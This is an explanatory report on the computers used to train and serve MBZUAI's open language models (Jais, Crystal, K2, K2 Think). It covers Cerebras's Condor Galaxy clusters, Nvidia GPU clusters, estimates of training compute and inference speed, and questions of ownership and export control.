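# The computers behind MBZUAI's open AI models: Condor Galaxy, the K2 GPU clusters and US export licences

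## The organisations, the two kinds of chip and how training compute is counted

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) is a graduate research university in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It has worked with commercial partners to release several open language models, which anyone may download and reuse: Jais, Crystal, K2 and K2 Think. A language model produces text by predicting one fragment after another, and training a large one takes hundreds or thousands of specialised processors running for weeks or months.

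In January 2026 the university announced K2 Think V2, a model for multi-step reasoning, jointly with the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 and the Californian computer maker Cerebras Systems. MBZUAI (2026) described the model as "fully sovereign" and its release as a milestone for the UAE's technological sovereignty. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) used the word in a narrower sense, for a model whose every training stage is open and relies on data that the university's own institute curated. Neither announcement names the hardware, which leaves open whose computers trained the model.

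### Who develops the models, who buys the machines and who builds them

MBZUAI develops its K2 models at the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), which has its headquarters in Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI (2025) launched the institute in May 2025 with further laboratories in Paris and in Sunnyvale, California, the city where Cerebras also has its head office. IFM's K2 team wrote *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on the 70-billion-parameter model beneath K2 Think V2. (Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.)

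These researchers publish through a project called LLM360. Most developers of open models release only the finished parameters, but LLM360 also releases the training data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Its work began before IFM existed and has never been purely Emirati. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the report on an earlier model called K2-65B, has authors from MBZUAI, the company Petuum and five American universities.

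G42 is the commercial side of the partnership. Its list of companies, *Invent a Better Everyday*, includes Core42 for cloud computing and infrastructure, Inception for AI products and Khazna for data centres. It is not always clear whether a model belongs to G42 or the university. In 2024 Microsoft credited the Arabic model Jais to G42, "in collaboration with" Cerebras and MBZUAI; a year later MBZUAI presented Jais as one of IFM's two flagship systems.

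Core42 also supplies the university with computing power. Its promotional case study *Engineering the future of AI research at scale* presents MBZUAI as a customer that trains its most advanced models on Core42's cloud. The cloud offers Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm processors, and according to Core42's *MBZUAI* (2026), the university wanted to move work between types of chip as its research changed.

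Cerebras designs processors and builds computers around them. It sells these computers, rents out time on them and helps customers to train models. In the prospectus for its May 2026 share offering, Cerebras reported that MBZUAI accounted for 62 per cent of its 2025 revenue and G42 for another 24 per cent. Both had bought systems outright. Cerebras added that MBZUAI and G42 are related parties to each other under US accounting rules. Organisations can be related parties through common control or significant influence, even if neither owns the other. Machines in the university's name and in G42's name may therefore not be under independent direction.

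The university's board also connects it to G42. MBZUAI's *Tahnoon bin Zayed issues resolution to reconstitute Board of Trustees* (2025) records that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi, reconstituted the board in February 2025. Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI board change signals new phase in university's development* identifies two of the nine trustees, Peng Xiao and Martin Edelman, as G42's chief executive and general counsel. The chairman, Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak, joined G42's board in 2020, when the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala bought into the group, according to MBZUAI's *H.E. Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak*. Another trustee, Lisa Su, runs the American chip company AMD. The overlap with G42 suggests that the two organisations share more than a supplier, though it does not prove that G42 steers the university's research or purchases.

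### Training, inference and two ways to build a machine

A language model needs computers for both training and inference. Training creates the model by processing a very large body of text and adjusting the model's parameters until it predicts that text well. Developers measure the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer people. Training and inference can run on different machines, so a model may depend on one organisation's computers for training and another's for inference. Cerebras advertises that its systems can run models that customers trained on other hardware, and K2 Think is one example.

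Most developers train on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that originally drew images on screens and that suit AI because they do many calculations at once. One GPU cannot hold a large model during training, so engineers network many of them and divide the work. Liu and colleagues spread K2-65B over 480 GPUs. The eight GPUs in each server shared the arithmetic of every layer. Four servers formed a chain, each holding a portion of the model's 80 layers and passing its results to the next. Fifteen such chains worked on different batches of text and combined their results after each step, which gives 8 × 4 × 15 = 480. Training speed depends on the links between the chips, because a GPU sits idle while it waits for data.

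Chip factories print many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then saw the wafer into separate chips. Cerebras instead leaves nearly the whole wafer in one piece and uses it as a single processor, the wafer-scale engine (WSE). *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), a technical analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the wafer carries 84 identical blocks in a grid of 12 by 7, and that Cerebras runs wires across the strips where a saw would normally cut. According to the same analysis, every wafer has flaws, so the design includes 970,000 small cores, of which Cerebras switches on 900,000 and routes around the rest.

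The current generation, the WSE-3, is a square of silicon about 21.5 centimetres on each side. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it with its 5-nanometre process. It has 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip, and data can move between that memory and the cores at 21 petabytes (21 million gigabytes) per second. Cerebras says this is 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200, a GPU package made of two chips. The wafer has about 29 times as much silicon as the B200 package, so its bandwidth per unit of area is roughly 90 times higher. This high bandwidth is the reason these machines answer users quickly. One WSE-3 with its power supply and cooling makes up a computer called the CS-3. The previous generation was the CS-2. G42's Condor Galaxy supercomputers join many such computers together.

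The design also has drawbacks. Xie and colleagues note that a current high-end GPU package carries 288 gigabytes of memory, over six times what the wafer holds, although the GPU's memory is far slower. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 140 gigabytes and would not fit on three wafers. Joining wafers is also awkward because a WSE-3 can exchange only 150 gigabytes per second with other hardware. Xie and colleagues consider this connection the weakest part of the machine.

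### Counting the work

Since the two kinds of machine differ so much, counting chips is a poor way to compare what went into different models. Researchers count arithmetic instead. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and training compute is the total number of them that a training run needs. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, a standard approximation is

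training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. To predict the next token, the machine multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, adding four operations. The formula leaves out some smaller items, such as the work of comparing tokens with one another in long texts, but it is usually close enough to compare models of similar design.

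K2-65B has 65 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (65 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The developers compared K2-65B with Llama 2 70B, an open model that Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens. The same formula gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 2 70B. The figure for K2-65B is 35 per cent lower, which matches the saving given on the model's download page, LLM360's *K2*. Nearly all of the saving comes from training on fewer tokens, because the two models are almost the same size.

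The token count is a little less certain than the match suggests. The data table on the download page adds up to 1.3 trillion tokens. If that covers only the main stage of training, a second stage of 69.3 billion tokens brings the total to 1.37 trillion and the saving to 36 per cent. However, Liu and colleagues also give 1.4 trillion for the main stage alone, which would reduce the saving to 32 per cent. All of these figures support a claim of "about a third".

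The formula also assumes that no training is repeated. Twice during K2-65B's training, the model's error jumped and stayed high, and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated the training from there. The 5.5 × 10^23 figure excludes this extra computation and any trial runs beforehand.

Supercomputer makers quote a different quantity, FLOPS with a capital S, which is a speed in operations per second. A machine that sustained one exaFLOPS, or 10^18 operations per second, would complete K2-65B's training in a little over six days. No real machine sustains its advertised peak, and the peak depends on what the maker counts. Arithmetic on shorter, less precise numbers runs faster, so a peak quoted for it is higher. Some makers also count multiplications by zero that the chip can skip.

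Cerebras advertises 125 petaFLOPS (0.125 exaFLOPS) for the WSE-3 with 16-bit numbers. Xie and colleagues explain that this figure assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight operations. Without skipping, the speed is 15.6 petaFLOPS. For the CS-2, Cerebras assumed a ten-to-one ratio between the speeds with and without skipping. On paper, a single WSE-3 would need 51 days for K2-65B's training at the advertised speed and 405 days at the lower one. An ordinary dense model has few zeros to skip, so the lower speed is the better guide to how fast the chip would train it.

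### Five questions to ask of any machine

Compute sovereignty is a country's control over the computing power it relies on. It differs from openness, which is what MBZUAI's researchers meant when they called K2 Think V2 sovereign. Anyone may inspect that model's data and repeat its training, but the training requires a suitable machine, which someone else may be able to withhold. Control over hardware can also be divided among different parties, so it helps to ask about each part of that control separately.

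1. Who owns it? An owner decides what runs on a machine and for how long, while a tenant has whatever the contract grants. Cerebras sells complete systems, rents them by the week or month and charges for inference by the token, so a developer can rely on its hardware without owning any.

2. Where does it stand? The courts and government of the host country can reach a machine whoever owns it. G42 gives location less weight. In AAP's *G42 Introduces Digital Embassies and Greenshield to Make AI Sovereignty Portable*, a company announcement from January 2026, Core42's interim chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, spoke of "sovereign AI clusters in North America, Europe and the UAE". Encryption and access rules may well keep a foreign host from reading the data, but they cannot stop it from ordering the operator to switch the machine off.

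3. Who operates it? The operator holds the passwords, installs the updates and decides whose job runs next. Cerebras sells a service in which its own staff manage clusters inside customers' data centres, so the owner of a machine does not necessarily run it.

4. Whose permission does it need? Cerebras warns investors that its products fall under US export controls and may leave the United States only with a licence or under an exception to the licensing rules. A buyer can have the money, the building and the electricity ready and still wait for an official in Washington.

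5. Who makes its chips? Cerebras designs the WSE-3 in California, but it relies on TSMC to produce it. A finished machine goes on working if the factory stops deliveries. The dependence shows when the owner wants to expand, or when the hardware grows old and needs replacing.

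## Condor Galaxy and the models trained on it: Jais and Crystal

In July 2023 G42 and Cerebras announced Condor Galaxy, a network of nine supercomputers for training AI models. Each supercomputer would link 64 of Cerebras's CS-2 computers, for a total of 576 CS-2s and an advertised 36 exaFLOPS. G42 expected the first three to open in the United States and the other six to follow during 2024. The companies have since announced sites for three of the nine, all in the United States.

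### Three machines out of nine

Condor Galaxy 1 (CG-1) is in Santa Clara, California, in a data centre run by Colovore. G42 owns the machine and Cerebras operates it. According to G42, it was the first dedicated AI supercomputer that Cerebras had both built and run with a partner. The two companies also sold time on it as a cloud service. CG-1 has 64 CS-2s with 54 million cores between them, and another 72,704 cores in ordinary AMD processors feed them data. Its advertised speed is 4 exaFLOPS with 16-bit numbers. It opened at half that size, and SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras Systems debuts powerful Condor Galaxy supercomputer to rival Nvidia* (2023) reported at the launch that it would double within weeks.

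The next two machines were originally planned for Austin, Texas, and Asheville, North Carolina, according to SiliconANGLE. In November 2023, however, the companies announced that CG-1 was complete and that they had started work on Condor Galaxy 2 (CG-2), also in California. The announcement, published in Industry Today as *Cerebras and G42 Complete 4 exaFLOP AI Supercomputer* (2023), gives CG-2 the same size and speed as CG-1. By March 2024, Cerebras (2024) was counting CG-2 as delivered.

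Condor Galaxy 3 (CG-3) is in Dallas, Texas. Cerebras built it from 64 CS-3 computers, which have twice the advertised speed of the older CS-2, so CG-3 is rated at 8 exaFLOPS. G42 originally expected it by the end of 2023, while Cerebras gave early 2024 in its version of the launch announcement. The date later moved to the second quarter of 2024. CG-3 brought the network to 16 exaFLOPS, which was 44 per cent of the planned capacity, with a third of the planned machines.

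More recent evidence points to the same three. In January 2026 Cerebras was still advertising Condor Galaxy at 16 exaFLOPS, the sum of CG-1, CG-2 and CG-3. In August 2026 its product page, *AI Supercomputers*, listed CG-3 in Dallas with 64 CS-3s. The evidence for CG-1 and CG-2 is stronger because it also comes from people who used them. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a 70-billion-parameter successor to the first Jais model, lists both as the machines used for training, with 64 CS-2s each.

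The best-supported count is therefore three machines, and the other six are on record only as plans. This count does not show how much Cerebras hardware the Emirati partners own, because G42 and MBZUAI both bought systems from Cerebras in 2025 and did not have to give them Condor Galaxy numbers.

### How the cluster trains a model

A CS-2 has 40 gigabytes of memory on its wafer, and training takes far more. The developers of Jais and Crystal used a standard method called AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight (another word for a parameter). If each number takes up four bytes, a 13-billion-parameter model needs

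13 × 10^9 × 3 × 4 bytes = 156 gigabytes.

Cerebras keeps all these numbers outside the wafers, in a store called MemoryX. A network called SwarmX connects the store to the CS-2s. Cerebras' *Condor Galaxy* lists 82 terabytes of memory for CG-1, over 500 times what this example needs.

Cerebras calls its training method weight streaming, because the weights flow through the wafers and never settle there. Sahu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Jais and Jais-chat*, describe the parts of the system. One training step runs roughly as follows:

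1. Servers divide the text for that step among the CS-2s. Crystal's developers used 2,112 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step and 16 CS-2s. An even division gives each computer 132 sequences, or about 270,000 tokens.

2. MemoryX sends out the weights of the model's first layer, and SwarmX delivers a copy to every CS-2. Each computer runs its own text through that layer and keeps the results on the wafer.

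3. The weights of the second layer follow, then those of the third, until the text has passed through the whole model.

4. Each CS-2 then makes the backward pass through the layers. It calculates a gradient for every weight, which is a number showing how the error would change if that weight changed slightly.

5. The gradients differ from one CS-2 to the next because each had different text. SwarmX adds them together on their way back to MemoryX, which uses the sum to update the weights. The next step starts from the updated weights.

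The wafer's slow connection to other hardware mattered less in Crystal's training because each CS-2 did a lot of arithmetic for every byte of weights it received. It used each weight in calculations for 270,000 tokens before the next layer's weights replaced it.

Engineers who use this method only have to divide the text. The team that trained K2-65B on GPUs also had to split the model, and such splits need tuning. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) reports that a carefully balanced way of dividing the text, each layer and the stack of layers ran up to 15 per cent faster on Nvidia A100 GPUs than a standard PyTorch method. On CG-2, according to Industry Today, engineers could adapt a 70-billion-parameter model on one CS-2 and then move to 64 without changing their code. They also didn't need Megatron or DeepSpeed, software packages that distribute models over GPUs.

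Cerebras emphasises this in its marketing. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said that set-up takes minutes on CG-1, compared with months of work by dozens of specialists on a large GPU cluster. The company told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024) that its systems suit organisations with little expertise in distributed computing. The method does remove work, but nobody has published a measurement to support Feldman's ratio. Some difficulties of training also remain. For example, Crystal's developers had to skip batches of data when the model's error suddenly jumped.

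Training also speeds up almost in proportion to the number of computers. *Jais 2* reports that 64 CS-2s ran close to 64 times as fast as one. But a cluster can scale perfectly while each of its computers runs far below its advertised speed, as happened with the first Jais model.

### Jais-13B: 25 days instead of nine hours

Researchers from Inception, MBZUAI and Cerebras trained Jais-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for Arabic and English, on 395 billion tokens. Arabic text was scarce, so the team collected 55 billion tokens of it, machine-translated enough English to reach 72 billion, and repeated the whole set 1.6 times to get 116 billion. That is 29 per cent of the training data, the share given in the paper's table. Elsewhere Sahu and colleagues put the Arabic share at 33 per cent, which is what one gets by counting only the Arabic and the 232 billion English tokens, without the programming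 code.

The team used 16 CS-2s in CG-1, a quarter of the finished machine, from 23 June to 18 July 2023. insideHPC's *Cerebras and UAE-based G42 Announce Condor Galaxy AI Supercomputer* (2023) dates the public announcement of Condor Galaxy to 20 July, two days after training ended.

By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training compute was

6 × (13 × 10^9) × (395 × 10^9) ≈ 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

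Sixteen CS-2s have an advertised peak of 1 exaFLOPS, a quarter of CG-1's rating. Data Center Frontier's *Cerebras and G42 Introduce First Piece of a Distributed AI Supercomputing Cloud* gives the same figure for Andromeda, an earlier Cerebras machine with 16 CS-2s. At that speed the training would have taken

(3.1 × 10^22) ÷ 10^18 ≈ 31,000 seconds, or about 8.6 hours.

It actually took 25 days, 70 times as long. The average speed was about 14 petaFLOPS, or 1.4 per cent of the advertised peak.

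Most of the gap arises because Cerebras's peak figure for the CS-2 assumes a tenfold gain from sparsity, or skipping zeros. Jais-13B had few zeros to skip, because SwiGLU, the function it applies inside each layer, almost never produces an exact zero. Without skipping, the 16 CS-2s have a peak of about 0.1 exaFLOPS, and the training would have taken 3.6 days at that speed. The remaining gap is a factor of seven, so the machines averaged about 14 per cent of this lower peak.

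Numerical precision may account for part of that factor. G42 quotes CG-1's speed for 16-bit numbers, but developers often keep some quantities at 32 bits to limit the rounding errors that build up over a long run, and 32-bit numbers are slower to process. Liu, Qiao and colleagues kept the weights of Amber, a model they trained on GPUs, at 32 bits. Sahu and colleagues do not give the precision in their account of the hardware, so the size of this effect for Jais is unknown.

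The rest is utilisation, the share of the time that the hardware spends on useful arithmetic. Cores wait for weights to arrive, and some layers do not fill the wafer. The run time is also the period between two calendar dates, so it may include stoppages and tests on a machine that was still under construction. The cluster may well have run faster than the average while it was training.

The paper's training settings are also inconsistent. Sahu and colleagues list 3,392 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step and a schedule of 100,551 steps, which multiply to 699 billion tokens, not 395 billion. A batch of about 1,920 sequences would give 395 billion, which is probably the correct total, since it recurs through the paper and agrees with the data table. If the cluster did process 699 billion tokens, it averaged 25 per cent of its dense peak, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

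The 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP covers only the final training run. It excludes the experiments the team also ran on CG-1 to choose the model size and mixture of languages for Jais. In these experiments, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on twice as much English as Arabic predicted Arabic text better than a 30-billion-parameter model trained on Arabic alone.

### Crystal: a second run on 16 systems

Crystal, first released as CrystalCoder, can be used to check these numbers. It has 6.7 billion parameters and handles both English and code. *Crystal* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model was trained in three phases, first on 345 billion tokens of mostly ordinary text, then on 927 billion that were 63 per cent code, and finally on 100 billion that concentrated on Python and web programming. Training on all 1.372 trillion tokens took 37 days on 16 CS-2s in CG-1.

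| | Jais-13B | Crystal |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 395 billion | 1.372 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Hardware | 16 CS-2s | 16 CS-2s |
| Time at advertised peak | 8.6 hours | 15 hours |
| Time at peak without skipping zeros | 3.6 days | 6.4 days |
| Actual time | 25 days | 37 days |
| Share of peak without skipping | 14 per cent | 17 per cent |

Crystal's figures are more consistent than those for Jais. For its two main phases, multiplying the number of steps by the batch size gives the stated token counts. If the 37 days cover only those two phases, the last figure in the table falls from 17 to 16 per cent. The two models therefore reached similar speeds on the same number of CS-2s, although one has nearly twice as many parameters as the other, so an unusual delay is unlikely to explain the result for Jais. Rated without skipping, the three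 Condor Galaxy machines would provide about 1.8 exaFLOPS in total instead of 16, and dense models like these two would use only a fraction of that.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues released Crystal together with Amber, which was trained on GPUs and also has 6.7 billion parameters. Amber's cluster of 224 A100 GPUs processed about 582,000 tokens per second, while Crystal's 16 CS-2s averaged about 429,000. Each CS-2 therefore processed tokens about as fast as ten A100s, and a complete CG-1 running at the same rate per machine would match about 660 of them. The true ratio may be somewhat higher, since Amber's figure is a speed during training and Crystal's is an average over the whole 37 days.

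The hardware had a small influence on Crystal's design. Many models of this type use RMSNorm, a simplified way of rescaling the numbers between layers, because it saves time on GPUs. CG-1 could run the older and fuller version, LayerNorm, efficiently, so the team kept it. The third phase of training used about 7 per cent of the training tokens and improved the model's Python, but it weakened most of its language skills. After further tuning for chat, models with and without the third phase performed about equally well, and Tao and colleagues concluded that the gain did not justify the extra phase.

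### From Jais-30B to Jais 2

Cerebras lists Jais-30B, the next and larger Arabic model, among the models trained on Condor Galaxy, but does not name the machine or the number of systems. In the November 2023 announcement, Core42's Andrew Jackson spoke of Jais-30B as already launched. CG-1 was the only completed machine at the time, so the version released by then must have trained on it.

*Jais 2* is more specific, reporting that IFM, Inception and Cerebras trained two new models from scratch, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on up to 64 CS-2s within CG-1 and CG-2. That is four times as many systems as the first Jais used, but only as many as one Condor Galaxy machine contains. The 2023 plan was to link the first three Condor Galaxy machines into a single machine of 192 computers. The developers do not mention CG-3, although its newer CS-3s were due to be available in 2024.

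The training data included 624 billion Arabic tokens and about 1.6 trillion tokens of other web text, mathematics and code. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this implies

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2.2 × 10^12) ≈ 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP,

or 30 times the compute of Jais-13B and about two-thirds more than that of K2-65B. The section on infrastructure gives no run time. At the advertised peak of 4 exaFLOPS, 64 CS-2s would finish in under three days. At the speeds that each CS-2 achieved on Jais-13B and Crystal, they would need five to six months.

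That estimate could be too long, because the developers changed the model in a way that may suit the hardware. They replaced the SwiGLU function with ReLU², which turns every negative input into exactly zero. A chip that skips zeros can, in principle, save work on the calculations that follow. The developers say the extra zeros make wider layers worthwhile, and they made these layers more than twice as wide, relative to the rest of the model, as those in Meta's Llama 3. Any speedup in training can't be calculated without a run time.

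After the main training on Condor Galaxy, the developers of Jais 2 taught the models to follow instructions and to prefer better answers, mostly on the same CS-2s. They ran the last stage, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), on Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs, but do not state who owned them or where they were. In GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same question and learns from those that score above the group's average. The public chat service runs the finished 70-billion-parameter model on Cerebras hardware at up to 2,000 tokens per second.

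## K2: trained on GPU clusters, with K2 Think served on Cerebras systems

LLM360 trained K2-65B on Nvidia GPUs, and IFM also used Nvidia GPUs to train K2-V2. Cerebras systems were used for inference, where they ran K2 Think for its users.

### K2-65B on Nvidia's cloud

K2-65B was trained on 480 Nvidia A100 GPUs, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, in 60 servers. Nvidia hosted and maintained them through its NVIDIA GPU Cloud service, so the developers depended on an American company to keep them running. Liu and colleagues do not give the location or run time in their account of the infrastructure.

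K2-65B's training time can be estimated from Amber, a smaller model that LLM360 trained on 224 A100s. Together, those GPUs processed 582,000 tokens per second, or about 104 trillion useful floating-point operations per second for each GPU. At the same rate per GPU, 480 GPUs would need about four months for K2-65B's 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, not counting stoppages.

Liu and colleagues report hardware problems almost every week, including dead GPUs, memory errors, file system failures and interruptions to Nvidia's cloud service. Because all the GPUs work in step, one failure halts the whole job. The team kept four spare servers, swapped one in when another failed, and restarted from the latest checkpoint. They saved 360 checkpoints during the main stage, about one every eight hours if the four-month estimate is right, which limited how much work a failure could destroy.

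### K2-V2: over eleven times the compute

K2-V2 needed a much larger cluster. *K2-V2* describes servers with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs each, and 141 gigabytes of memory per GPU, but does not give the number of servers. The training settings imply it:

- Each training step used 1,200 sequences of text.
- Each copy of the model processed three of them, which makes 400 copies.
- Each copy occupied eight GPUs, and 400 × 8 = 3,200.

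The batch size also supports this figure. The team's formula for the best batch size suggested 1,136 sequences, but they raised it to 1,200 to suit the hardware. Only 1,200 divides evenly among 400 copies.

The H200's larger memory also simplified training. Each copy of K2-65B had spanned a chain of four servers, and GPUs in such a chain spend some time waiting for one another. A copy of K2-V2 fitted on a single server, so the team no longer needed the chain.

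The main stage of training used 12.25 trillion tokens. Four further stages, which introduced worked reasoning and longer texts, added 2.72 trillion. By the usual formula, the training compute was

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (14.97 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is 11.5 times the compute of K2-65B and about seven times that of the largest Jais 2 model. Sixty-four CS-2s running at the speed they reached on Crystal would take nearly three years to do this much computation.

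The GPUs did more arithmetic than the formula counts. To save memory in the main stage, the team had the GPUs discard intermediate results and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the forward pass adds two operations to the usual six, or a third more work. The formula also omits the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. The last stage, which had less than 1 per cent of the training tokens, used texts of up to 524,288 tokens. For a text of that length, the comparisons take about five times as much arithmetic as everything else.

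| | K2-65B | K2-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 15.0 trillion |
| Training compute | 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GPUs | 480 A100s | H200s, probably 3,200 |
| Host | Nvidia | Not stated |
| Location | Not stated | Not stated |
| Run time | Not stated; estimated at four months | Not stated; estimated at ten weeks |

The ten-week estimate assumes 3,200 GPUs running at a third of their peak. An H200 can do roughly one petaFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, so the cluster would need at least 23 days at full speed.

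*K2-V2* describes a tool, called submitter, that checked for faults and restarted the job automatically. A separate monitor returned training to an earlier checkpoint when the model's error rose and stayed high, as it did around step 464,000 of 1.25 million. The paper doesn't include a count of hardware failures like the one for K2-65B.

The owner of the H200s is also unknown. Core42, which supplies the university with cloud computing, is only a candidate. The gap is striking because MBZUAI's launch article for K2-V2 includes "infrastructure details" in its list of what a truly open model must provide. The published details cover batch sizes, software and the division of work, which helps other engineers repeat the training, but they do not show who could have stopped it.

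Both technical reports discuss how to divide a model among GPUs, but neither explains the choice of GPUs over Cerebras machines.

IFM has since released larger models. In September 2026 MBZUAI (2026) announced K2 Horizon, six fully open models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the two largest as mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parts. The largest uses about 23 billion parameters per token, so training it takes a third as much arithmetic per token as training K2-V2. But all 375 billion parameters must still be kept in memory, which takes 750 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

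### From Qwen to a "fully sovereign" model

The first K2 Think, released in September 2025, was built on Qwen2.5-32B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than on a K2 model. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *K2-Think*, chose it because it was small enough for quick experiments and had no prior tuning for reasoning, so any improvement would come from their own methods. They first trained it on worked solutions to problems, then used reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 tasks whose answers a program can check. For the reinforcement learning they used GRPO, the same method as Jais 2.

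K2 Think V2 applies a similar recipe to K2-V2. MBZUAI describes about 200 steps of reinforcement learning with answers of up to 32,000 tokens, then 50 more with answers of up to 64,000.

Neither account of the reinforcement learning specifies the processors used. They were probably GPUs, since the developers of Jais 2 used GPUs for GRPO. The amount of text was small. Even if K2 Think V2 had written 16 answers of the maximum length to each of 256 questions at every step, it would have produced 40 billion tokens, or 0.3 per cent of the number used to train K2-V2.

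IFM calls only V2 "fully sovereign" because its base model changed from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to K2-V2. Anyone can download Qwen2.5, but MBZUAI's article *K2-V2* says that developers cannot find out which data and methods went into Chinese models of this kind, and so cannot reproduce or audit them. With K2-V2 as the base, IFM could publish every stage. LLM360's *K2 Think*, the download page for the first version, accordingly uses the more modest label "open-weights" for that model.

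The claim covers only data and weights, and foreign models generated a good deal of V2's data, though MBZUAI describes all of it as "IFM-curated". A model from the French company Mistral produced about 16 per cent of the data in K2-V2's main training stage by turning existing documents into questions and answers. For the later stages, the team collected over 250 million mathematical problems and had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B write the solutions, so V2 learned some of its reasoning from Chinese and American models. IFM selected and published this material, so outsiders can inspect it, unlike Qwen2.5's training data.

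### What 2,000 tokens per second requires

K2 Think writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, so its speed matters more than that of an ordinary chatbot. Cheng and colleagues report about 2,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, at which a 32,000-token answer takes about 16 seconds. At the 200 tokens per second they give for a typical cloud service, the same answer would take 2 minutes and 40 seconds.

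Memory bandwidth is the main obstacle to such speeds. A language model cannot begin a token until it has finished the one before, and in a dense model every token requires every parameter. At two bytes per parameter, K2 Think's 32 billion parameters occupy 64 gigabytes. If the processor reads them all from memory for each token, one user needs

64 gigabytes × 2,000 per second = 128 terabytes per second.

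Cerebras's comparison of the two chips implies that Nvidia's B200 can read about 8 terabytes per second, so a single B200 could produce at most 125 tokens per second for one user. Sixteen B200s would have enough bandwidth in theory, but they would lose time exchanging results within each layer.

Much of the half-millisecond K2 Think takes per token on Cerebras wafers probably goes on delays, because each layer has to wait for the previous one and results have to travel between wafers. Neither memory bandwidth nor arithmetic limits it to 2,000 tokens per second. The WSE-3's memory bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second is 164 times the requirement, and the arithmetic would use less than 1 per cent of the speed the wafer can reach without skipping zeros.

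At two bytes per parameter, K2 Think takes up 64 gigabytes. A WSE-3 wafer holds 44 gigabytes, so the model needs at least two. Two wafers hold 88 gigabytes, which leaves 24 for other data. At one byte per parameter, the model would take up 32 gigabytes and fit on one wafer. The descriptions of the service by Cheng and colleagues and by Cerebras don't give the precision or the number of wafers.

Keeping the parameters in an external store, as Condor Galaxy does during training, would be too slow for serving K2 Think. In training, each weight is used for many thousands of tokens every time it is sent, but generating a single user's answer would require sending the whole model again for every token. Sending 64 gigabytes through the wafer's 150-gigabyte-per-second connection would take 0.43 seconds, limiting the user to just over two tokens per second.

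Cerebras avoids this by dividing a model by layers and leaving each group of layers on its own wafer. Only the intermediate results for the current token, which are small, cross the connection. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras spreads Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 over four wafers this way. While one wafer works on a user's token, the other three have nothing to do for that user, so the system needs at least four requests in progress to keep all four wafers busy.

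### Speculative decoding

Cheng and colleagues also use speculative decoding, which reduces the number of times the processor has to read the model. The general method works as follows:

1. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens.
2. The large model checks all the guesses in one pass, reading its parameters once. It can do this because the proposed text is already there, and it does not have to wait for its own output.
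3. The system accepts the guesses up to the first one that fails the check, replaces that one with a token from the large model, and starts again.

With a suitable rule for accepting guesses, the output follows the same probabilities as the large model's own, so the user loses no quality. The required bandwidth becomes

size of the model × tokens per second ÷ average tokens gained per pass.

If each pass yields four tokens, K2 Think needs 32 terabytes per second instead of 128, plus whatever the small model uses. Cheng and colleagues do not report the average number of tokens per pass, so the saving is unknown.

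GPUs can use speculative decoding too. At four tokens per pass, the ceiling for a single B200 would rise from 125 to 500 tokens per second. A fair comparison with Cerebras therefore has to use speculative decoding on both systems or neither.

### "Over 6x" or "10x"

Cerebras has published two different figures for K2 Think's speed advantage. In its launch announcement, Cerebras (2025) said the model rivalled much larger ones, such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, "while running over 6x faster". That figure combines the effects of the hardware and the model's size, since a smaller model has fewer parameters to read and would be faster on any machine.

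On its *K2 Think* product page, Cerebras advertises the model as "10x faster than GPUs". The ratio matches that of Cheng and colleagues, who compare 2,000 tokens per second on Cerebras with a "nominal" 200 on a regular cloud provider. They do not name the provider, the GPU or the software. At 16 bits and without speculative decoding, 200 tokens per second would require 12.8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, more than one B200 can supply. The baseline must therefore have used several GPUs, lower precision or some form of speculative decoding, and a different choice would change the ratio. In a footnote, Cerebras attributes its comparisons to third-party or internal tests and warns that results may vary.

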